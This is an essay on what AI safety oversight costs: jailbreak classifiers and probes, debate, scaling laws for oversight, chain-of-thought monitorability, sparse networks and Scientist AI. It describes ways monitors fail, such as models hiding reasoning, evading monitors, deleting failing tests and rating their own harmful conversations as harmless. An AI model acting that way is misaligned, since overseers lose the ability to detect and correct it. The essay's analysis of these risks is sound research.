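Nobody can prove that a language model's answers are safe, but a developer can use extra computing power to check them. This running cost grows with sales, but it can fall substantially relative to the cost of producing the answers. Anthropic reduced the overhead of one such check from 23.7% to about 1% in a year.

### What each kind of check costs

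A *classifier* is a model that scores how likely text is to be harmful. An input classifier reads the customer's request, and an output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. If either score passes a threshold, the system refuses the request or cuts off the answer.

The cost depends on the size of the classifier and how much it reads. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an average exchange cost about 6.7 cents. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku could read the whole exchange for about 1.6 cents, an overhead of about 24%. If Sonnet did the checking, the overhead would be about 89%, or 100% if it also wrote out its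 reasoning before each verdict.

A second model can also review an answer in more depth, for example by looking for bugs in a program. The developer then pays for the second model to read the exchange and write a critique, and a good reviewer may cost as much as the model it reviews.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a kind of review that takes less computing power, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply. A model trying to do harm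 would also have a reason to rate its own conversations as harmless, so the method is better suited to catching misuse by customers.

The main model can also reason for longer before it answers, which gives it more chance to detect that a request is a trick. In the average exchange above, 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning would cost 3 cents, an overhead of 45%. Sharma and colleagues cite promising research on this approach but warn that it adds delay and that the overhead could be large, depending on how much reasoning the model needs.

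In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks one. The work grows quickly with the number of rounds, because everyone has to read what the others have written. If both debaters speak at the same time in each of r rounds, they write 2r speeches. The debaters and judge together read 2r² speeches, counting repeats, unless they can reuse earlier processing. Going from three rounds to six therefore raises the number of readings from 18 to 72.

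### How Anthropic cut the overhead

Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, requests worded so that a model gives information it should withhold. Sharma and colleagues wrote rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content, used a model to generate examples from them, and trained the classifiers on those examples. They were most concerned about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject such as chemical weapons.

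The 2025 paper's best-known results come from two different systems. One was a prototype whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But it refused about 44% of ordinary customer traffic, too much for a commercial product.

The later version used smaller classifiers and had the 23.7% overhead. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily be 50% larger.

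*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this system. Attackers had found ways to make a request and its answer each look harmless alone, so the researchers first replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single one that read the request and answer together. This took 50% more computing power than the old pair.

They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. The first classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the second, which decides whether to refuse. Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers another check, the developer can make that stage very cautious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, which discarded most of the candidates with a test that needed little compute.

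In Anthropic's version, the cheap classifier cost a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The two together therefore cost 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of running the expensive one on everything. Most of that was still the first stage. (The total saving at this step was larger, a factor of 5.4, because a newer small model and more efficient software had also made the expensive classifier about three times cheaper.)

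The last change replaced the first-stage classifier with a *linear probe*. While the main model writes, it produces millions of intermediate numbers that it would normally discard. The probe multiplies some of these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The first stage then added almost no computation, and it passed on only 5.5% of traffic, down from 43%, which is roughly an eightfold reduction.

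| Design | Computing cost of the check (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cheaper chips can't explain this fall, because they would have made running Claude cheaper too.

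Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new design has an overhead of roughly 1% and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 1% applies to Claude Opus 4.0, an expensive model. On a model that cost a fifth as much to run, the same check would add about 5%. The old design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it, so the new architecture accounts for a small part of the drop in refusals. Better thresholds, different training data or different traffic may account for the rest.

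The evidence that the final design is more robust is also weaker than it looks in the table. Its rate comes from one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the 2025 design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding so few. Testers found no universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the test programme found some for the preceding two-stage version. The much lower cost is well established, and the results show no sign that Anthropic weakened protection to achieve it.

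### A uniform check and a staged one

Suppose a company answers a million requests a day at 5 cents each, and 100 of them are dangerous. It can run a classifier on every request for 1 cent each. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A person reviews each flagged request, which takes about five minutes and costs $5, and each false alarm loses the company $2 in business by annoying a customer.

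The alternative is to start with a probe that costs $50 a day. The probe passes 98% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones to the same classifier. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests it receives. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones it receives, because these look more suspicious than average.

| Daily cost | Classifier on everything | Probe, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
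| Probe | $0 | $50 |
| Classifier | $10,000 | $501 |
| Human review | $5,475 | $5,465 |
| Business lost to false alarms | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $17,475 | $8,016 |
| Total as a share of the cost of answering | 35% | 16% |
| Dangerous requests caught | 95 | 93 |

Staging cuts the computing cost by about 94% but the total cost by only 54%. Human reviewers account for two-thirds of the staged design's cost. They have to check almost 1,100 requests a day, over 90% of them harmless, which would take a team of about a dozen.

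The uniform check catches two more dangerous requests a day, at an extra cost of nearly $5,000 each. That could be good value if the requests concern biological weapons. But the company could first try lowering the probe's threshold. Sending on 10% of harmless requests instead of 5% would cost about $500 more in computing and might make up most of the difference in dangerous requests caught.

If computing then becomes 90% cheaper, answering the requests costs $5,000 a day. The staged check costs about $7,500 a day, because reviewers' wages and lost business stay the same. The cost of the check has fallen slightly in dollars but risen from 16% to 150% of the cost of answering. A developer that expects cheap computing to make oversight affordable should therefore find out how much of its oversight is done by people.

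The company can reduce the cost of human review by reviewing fewer cases. Self-assessment helps choose which ones by giving each conversation a priority score. If reviewers look at only the 200 most urgent cases a day, their cost falls to $1,000, but they will miss any dangerous requests that the model ranked lower. The company could also let the classifier refuse requests without review, if it can tolerate the mistakes.

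### What debate buys

A classifier only has to recognise forbidden content. Judging whether a difficult answer is correct is harder, particularly if the judge lacks information that the model used to write it. Supporters of debate hope that the judge won't need to work out the answer, because each debater will point out the other's mistakes.

Theoretical results suggest that this should save human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that very little can be enough even for complex problems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a related protocol in which the judge consults a trusted source only about disputed steps. The number of consultations grows more slowly than the computation under dispute. Both results assume idealised debaters and judges, and experiments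 have been less encouraging.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who often started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. The share of people choosing the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one side, people did no better than before. Debate clearly helped, but guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is still a weak basis for an important decision.

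AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Using more computing power to run panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. For people, however, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

More computing power helps when it gives the judge information it doesn't have. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge with a measure that penalises both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones. Criticism raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two.

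In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but a developer can test it cheaply before paying for a critic.

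Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second model to defend its own solution did not match the gain from adding a critic. A developer using debate to check finished answers should therefore probably run only one independent critique. Longer debates might be useful for training models, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

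The best format may also change as judges improve. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this format raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but lowered stronger judges' results by about 3%. A company that builds its oversight around one format might have to replace that format when it upgrades its judge.

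### Whether the checker has to grow

A checker's overhead will shrink if the checker can grow more slowly than the main model, but not if it must grow as fast.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between AI models, in which a guard tries to detect or stop an opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, which gives the guard's chance of winning as:

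1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating in that game minus the guard's. With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If the opponent gains 200 points and the guard doesn't improve, the guard's chance of winning falls to 24%, or to 9% if the opponent gains 400.

The gap widens faster in some games than in others. When the task was to hide malicious behaviour in a program, opponents gained more from general ability than guards did, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a hidden function that worked. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

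Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. The estimated success rate ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI system to 51.7% in debate, where a judge choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. Success rates generally fell further at larger gaps. The games are artificial and the models are old, so these percentages are poor estimates for a real monitor in 2026, but they suggest that a developer can't keep the same checker indefinitely when it has to outwit the system it oversees.

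A checker can be weaker if its job is to recognise forbidden content. Instructions for making a chemical weapon, for example, don't change much when the model writing them improves. Anthropic uses a classifier built from its small Haiku 4.5 model to guard the larger Sonnet 4.5. But when Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones were consistently more robust. New models may also give attackers better ways to disguise a request.

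Probes and self-assessment partly avoid the problem because they use the main model's own abilities, which improve with each new version at little extra cost. The developer still has to retrain the probe and confirm that the model's self-assessments are honest.

Staging limits the extra computing needed if the larger checker has to grow. Suppose a probe that uses almost no computing passes 5.5% of requests to a checker that uses a fifth as much computing as the answer. The overhead is then about 1.1%. It rises to 5.5% if the checker needs as much computing as the main model, and to 55% if a proper review takes ten times as much computing as the answer.

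This works only if a test that takes little computing can identify the suspicious cases. Requests about weapons usually contain some sign of their subject, but a subtly wrong research result may look like a correct one until somebody repeats the work. The developer would then have to run the full check on every result, and if that check took ten times as much computing as the answer, the overhead would be 1,000%. The fall to 1% is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it will take to check advanced research. The 1% figure also doesn't cover all the oversight a company needs today, since OpenAI's safety monitoring was still adding about 20% to its computing in August 2026.

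A company that waited a year to adopt these classifiers could have skipped the version that used 23.7% more computing power, because Anthropic published both designs. Using a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a model over the internet would have to rely on its supplier. Apart from that, waiting would have cost little in retrofits, so the case for using the extra 23.7% in early 2025 depended mostly on the harm an unguarded model might have done that year.

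## AI models built to be easier to inspect

Classifiers and reviewing models check an AI system from outside. Developers can also build a model so that people can see more of how it reaches an answer. This usually makes the model less efficient, so it must compete with cheaper designs that are harder to inspect. Models that write out their reasoning are already widely sold. Models with most of their connections removed exist only as small research models, and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is mostly a theoretical proposal.

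### Written and hidden reasoning

A language model produces one token at a time, running its whole network for each one. If the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, later passes through the network can build on them, much as a person uses notes in a long calculation. These steps, called a *chain of thought*, make models better at hard problems, and people or monitoring programs can read them.

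However, written text can carry far less information than the network's internal state. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Inside the network, the same step might be a list of 4,000 numbers, which could hold 64,000 bits at 16 bits each. Later passes can look up some of these internal results, but in an ordinary model only the written token carries the finished result of one pass back to the start of the next.

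Researchers have found ways around this. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model called Coconut to feed its last internal state back in as the next input, without choosing a word. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that could run the same block of layers many times before writing each token. This repetition is called *recurrent depth*, and a model that uses it is a *looped* model.

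Hidden reasoning can save a lot of computation. Suppose an ordinary model solves a problem by writing 1,000 tokens, while a looped model runs its whole network four times per token but needs only 100 tokens. The looped model makes 400 passes instead of 1,000, so the ordinary model, whose reasoning is readable, uses 2.5 times as much computation. The looped model also gives a monitor only a tenth as much text to read.

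Commercial models now use looping. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. A September 2026 commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports OpenAI's claim that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that this did minimal harm to monitoring. The commentary is sceptical because monitoring worsened more than earlier trends would predict.

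A developer may not notice the harm by watching how much a model writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped models from the Ouro family on eight tasks. On most tasks, the models wrote about as much with eight loops as with four. Across 32 comparisons, changes in the length of the reasoning had no significant correlation with changes in how useful it was to a monitor. Length is therefore a poor substitute for testing the monitor, although a sample this small could have missed a modest relationship.

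### Why developers want to keep reasoning readable

If a programming agent writes in its chain of thought that it will make a failing test pass by deleting the test, a monitor can stop it first. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this gives developers an unusual chance to detect an intention to misbehave. They accept that monitors will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using them alongside other methods. They also warn that this chance may be fragile and ask developers to consider it in design decisions. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make such decisions, contributed to the paper.

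Developers can measure part of what they would lose by giving up readable reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use an AI model to score *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A solution that jumps from the question to the result in clear English is legible but has poor coverage. Several leading models scored high on difficult tests in 2025. These scores describe models in ordinary use, and Emmons and colleagues say developers need separate tests for models that deliberately evade a monitor.

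Less than a year later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In its safety report on the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledged a drop in monitorability and said that similar drops in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could handle maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The commentary's author would have expected five to nine minutes. Some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the estimate too high.

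OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this will continue. It measures how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how well the model can control what it writes when it does. Models can do more without written reasoning when their base model, the version before specialised training, has lower *perplexity*, meaning it predicts text better. Some architectural changes have the same effect. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning, and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

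Readable reasoning is an unusual kind of safer design. A carmaker that fits lidar will still have a working sensor on next year's model, but an AI developer can keep the same architecture, refuse to use hidden reasoning, and still get less information from the chain of thought each year as its models get better at prediction, which is every developer's goal.

The other measure, how well models can control their written reasoning, has been hard to forecast. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, for example when users told them to avoid a certain word in their reasoning, and that they got worse with more training after the base model. But in November OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, a large part of that later training, can make them better at it. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time,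 GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A developer that had relied on the March trend would have had to change its plan by September.

Outside OpenAI, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

### Paying for reasoning that people can read

So far, readable reasoning has cost developers little, because models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Developers pay more when they turn down a more efficient design to keep the reasoning readable. That could mean leaving out recurrent depth, or using a weaker base model that has to write more.

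Suppose a strong model costs 5 units per token and solves a problem in 400 tokens, for a total of 2,000. A weaker model costs 1 unit per token but needs 3,000 tokens, so its total is 3,000, or 50% more. If the next strong model needs only 100 tokens at the same price per token, its total drops to 500, and the weaker model is now six times as expensive. The customer would also wait longer for the weaker model's answer, and it might never solve the hardest problems.

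Cheaper tokens lower the cost of both architectures, so the safer one's relative cost premium will fall only if researchers make strong models' written reasoning more informative. Penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning is risky, because the model may learn to hide the bad reasoning while still behaving badly.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards chains of thought for having high *mutual information* with the model's output, without using a monitor. Reading such reasoning greatly reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. For example, if a model gives two answers equally often, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the observer predict either answer correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

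Bakker and Anwar's team tried this on three kinds of models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including models trained to write shorter reasoning and models trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The extra training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been degraded.

This could be worth the money, because a training stage is mostly a one-off cost, while a less efficient model costs more every time someone uses it. But a chain of thought that only stated the answer in advance would also have high mutual information with the output. Such a chain of thought would let a monitor block a dangerous answer but would not show why the model was going to give it. The method also has to keep working as base models improve, and restoring deliberately damaged reasoning may be easier than preserving reasoning that a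 very capable model can answer without.

Readable reasoning is therefore a better bet for the next model or two than for the next decade. It's cheap to keep for now, and a company that builds its next model around hidden reasoning can't easily go back without training another. Still, a company that relies on the chain of thought should decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. Each condition depends on the one before it, so if several indicators get worse together, the earliest in the sequence shows where monitoring first failed.

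Competition makes it harder for developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki, Korbak and their co-authors ask developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report it to the EU's AI Office. Reporting makes it harder for a developer to abandon the safer design unnoticed, though it doesn't lower the cost of readable reasoning.

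### Networks with most of the connections removed

Even a full chain of thought contains only the text the model wrote. To see the calculation that produced that text, researchers have to trace numbers through the network. This is very hard in an ordinary *dense* network, where almost every possible connection is in use and a single unit can take part in many unrelated calculations.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI models with far fewer connections than ordinary ones. A connection's *weight* is the number by which the network multiplies the signal passing through it, so a weight of zero removes the connection. Training begins with an ordinary dense network. After every step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer weights over roughly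 the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a *circuit*, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling the circuit and leaving the rest of the network alone badly damaged performance.

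One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Correctly predicting a new failure is good evidence that they understood the circuit. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

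| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections from those parts to the rest of the network | Could people trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close quoted text | 4 | 41 | Probably |
| Track whether a variable is text or a set | 7 | 100 | Perhaps not |
| Count brackets | 6 | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the explanation | Probably not |

The table shows how quickly the work grows, even for tasks a beginner could do. Each explanation took a researcher about a day. At that rate, one person would need 400 years to explain 100,000 behaviours, and a behaviour as complex as deception would surely take longer to explain than the handling of brackets. Gao and colleagues hope AI can automate the work, but they admit that very capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

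### A premium of 100 to 1,000 times

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model costs $1 billion to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Researchers can reduce some of this inefficiency. For example, the training method leaves many units that never do anything useful. But much of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers. In a sparse network, the useful numbers are scattered among zeros, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses slower circuits that can handle the numbers one at a time.

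On Nvidia's H100 chip, the fast circuits can do about 989 trillion operations a second and the slower ones about 60 trillion. Based on these speeds alone, the slower circuits should finish first when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, because they can skip the zeros. In practice, Gao and colleagues found them more efficient below about 1%, probably because fetching scattered numbers also takes time. These savings are easier to get when running a model than when training one, because training still requires dense calculations to work out which connections to keep.

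A chip designed for sparse networks wouldn't close the efficiency gap with dense ones either, because the extra wiring needed to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit would leave less room for the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency, and that training a leading model this way is infeasible.

If researchers halved the gap every year, sparse models would catch up in seven to ten years, but the gap should stop shrinking before then because of the hardware limit. Chipmakers and AI companies are also spending heavily to make dense models more efficient, which makes them harder to catch. Paying a safety premium for sparse models in the hope that they become commercially competitive is therefore a very unpromising bet.

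The premium matters much less if nobody has to sell the sparse model. If a small dense model costs $10,000 to train, a sparse one of equal ability costs $1 million to $10 million, which a large AI company can easily afford for research. Gao and colleagues want to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. The bracket trick suggests that some knowledge carries over from sparse models to dense ones.

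The researchers also trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between its internal signals and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

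A developer could use bridges to limit the expense by explaining only one important kind of behaviour. For example, it could train a sparse model only on text that involves deception and connect it to the dense model that customers use. But the developer would have to know what kinds of text to include, and it might miss deception that looked like something else.

Follow-up work supports the claim that these networks are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, a far larger share than in dense ones. The tests included one of Gao's coding models and, for comparison, a dense Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Researchers would still need to explain how the weights work together, since one weight can belong to many circuits and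 do something different in each.

Size remains the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and more interpretable, but it also added zeros for the chip to handle. A developer following this research should therefore pay less attention to falling computing costs than to whether the explanations still predict new failures in larger models, and whether those failures also occur in the dense models it sells.

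### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, wants to change what AI systems do as well as how easily people can inspect them. Companies train today's models to imitate people and to get results. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that such training can give a system goals its designers never intended. Bengio's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. LawZero compares it to a scientific theory, which describes how the world is, not how it ought to be.

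As Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, the system would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answer would take account of every plausible theory, weighted by how probable that theory is:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an ordinary AI agent tries to install an update on a hospital's computers, and the hospital asks Scientist AI how likely the update is to cause an outage. Scientist AI assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the update works with all the equipment, which would make the risk 1%, and a 10% probability to the theory that it conflicts with some older machines, which would make the risk 50%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. If the hospital allows a risk of up to 2%, it will block the update, but a system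 that used only the most likely theory would have allowed it. If the theories are readable, the hospital's engineers can also see that most of the risk comes from the older machines and check them.

Real questions have too many possible theories to list. The system could generate a sample of theories for each question, but if it considered 100 and each took as much computing as an ordinary model's answer, the prediction would take 100 times as much. Developers could instead train a network to estimate the weighted answer directly. This would move most of the computing into training, but they would have to check that the network's estimates were close to the true weighted answers, particularly for rare disasters.

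A system that only makes predictions also does less for customers than an agent that books flights or writes software. A company could sell the agent and use Scientist AI to check only its riskier actions, but even rare checks add up if each one is very expensive. A cheaper alternative is to have an ordinary language model estimate the risk. This option improves with every new model at no extra cost to the developer, so Scientist AI has to be much more trustworthy to justify its higher cost.

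LawZero's July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, provides a mathematical framework for arguing that such a system would be safe. The conclusion applies to a real system only if it meets the framework's assumptions. A large network trained to predict well might still develop something like a goal, and showing that it hasn't could be as hard as inspecting any other large network.

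A mathematical framework also can't show how prices will change. To forecast the premium, a developer would need to compare the computing costs and accuracy of working versions in at least two sizes with those of ordinary models. If the larger version needed a smaller multiple of the ordinary model's computing, the developer would have some reason to expect the premium to fall. Until that comparison is possible, funding Scientist AI makes sense as research, but a company can't responsibly plan a product that depends on it becoming affordable by a particular date.

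## How deploying first shapes which safety methods survive

Sparse networks and Scientist AI have no paying customers, while the dense models they would replace bring in billions of dollars a year and keep getting cheaper. Part of the cost gap comes from the designs themselves, but the rest may exist only because dense models reached the market first. If so, a safety method can fail even though it would have been affordable with as many buyers as dense models have.

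### How an early lead grows

Putting a product on the market helps its design improve and spread. Sales pay for engineers to improve it, and users generate data, as Tesla's drivers do. Programmers write tools for it, and students learn the skills its makers are hiring for. Chipmakers build hardware around the calculations it uses most, and regulators write rules with it in mind. A rival design whose cost would fall with volume gets none of this help and stays expensive.

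The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how such a lead can decide the outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can become locked in to a technology that isn't the most efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not get it out. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces an example from the article. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose whichever of two technologies is worth more to them that day. Every earlier user of a technology makes it a little more valuable to the next buyer:

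value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (number already using A)

value of B = 4 + 0.3 × (number already using B)

Suppose A is a cheap design and B is a verifiable one that improves faster with use. The first buyer can get a value of 10 from A or 4 from B, and so chooses A. That use improves A, so the second buyer can get 10.1 from A but still only 4 from B, and also chooses A. After 100 buyers, everyone has A, and the total value is 1,495. If all 100 had chosen B, the total would have been 1,885, or 26% more, but no single buyer would have gained by switching to B.

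A sponsor could change this by paying early buyers to choose B. The first buyer needs 6, the second 5.7, and so on until B has 20 users and can match A without payments. The payments total 63. But if the sponsor runs out of money after ten buyers, it will have spent 46.5 without making B competitive, because the eleventh buyer still gets only 7 from B.

| Users A already has | Payments needed before B sells unaided | Change in total value if the next 100 buyers all choose B |
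|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | +390 |
| 20 | 111 | +190 |
| 50 | 207 | −110 |

Once A has 50 users, the sponsor has to pay more than three times as much, and the next 100 buyers would be better off staying with A. Switching would make sense again only if more than 111 buyers were still to come.

An early lead also matters when neither design is better. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) describes a market where buyers arrive in random order and half initially prefer each technology. With the numbers Puffert gives for this version, once a technology is more than 20 users ahead, every later buyer chooses it, including those who would have preferred the other one. Each technology has a 50% chance of winning from an equal start, but if one company ships early and gets ten users ahead, its chance rises to 31/42, or about 74%.

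### Why a better design sometimes wins anyway

In Arthur's model, buyers can't wait, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that real markets have owners who can see a profit in the better technology. An owner of B could pay out the 63 and recover it later, since the hundredth buyer would get 33.7 from B and only 10 from A. B would lose only if nobody knew how good it could become or nobody could make money from knowing. They add that if nobody could have known, choosing A was bad luck, not a market failure.

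Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous examples of lock-in to inferior technology. According to Puffert, the studies they cite put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage over QWERTY, which typists are often said to be stuck with, at 2–6% at most. In home video, Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which could record for longer, went on sale there in 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months.

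Puffert argues that people usually have poor foresight about new technologies, and that a market can settle on one before anyone knows what the others could do. That seems right for AI, where forecasts of how much more safer architectures will cost are so uncertain.

Paying early buyers to adopt a technology also works less well for safety methods, because the owner may collect too little of the benefit to make the payments worthwhile. A carmaker can charge its customers for a sensor that protects them, but it can't charge pedestrians for protecting them too. Anthropic published both of its classifier designs, so its competitors can copy them for free. Safety methods whose benefits customers can see for themselves have better prospects, because they can overtake a rival that starts ahead, as VHS did.

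### Reactors designed for submarines

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes this as a case of lock-in to a technology that many consider inferior. The US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and it was well established by the time other types were ready.

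According to NEI Magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The magazine agrees with Cowan that light water was chosen largely for non-technical reasons. A submarine needs a compact reactor, but compactness matters much less for a power station on land.

It's harder to show that the world chose badly, because nobody knows how well gas-cooled reactors would have done with the same investment. Britain kept building them, and some of its stations were many years late and far over budget. The lock-in also wasn't complete, since Canada developed its own heavy-water reactors.

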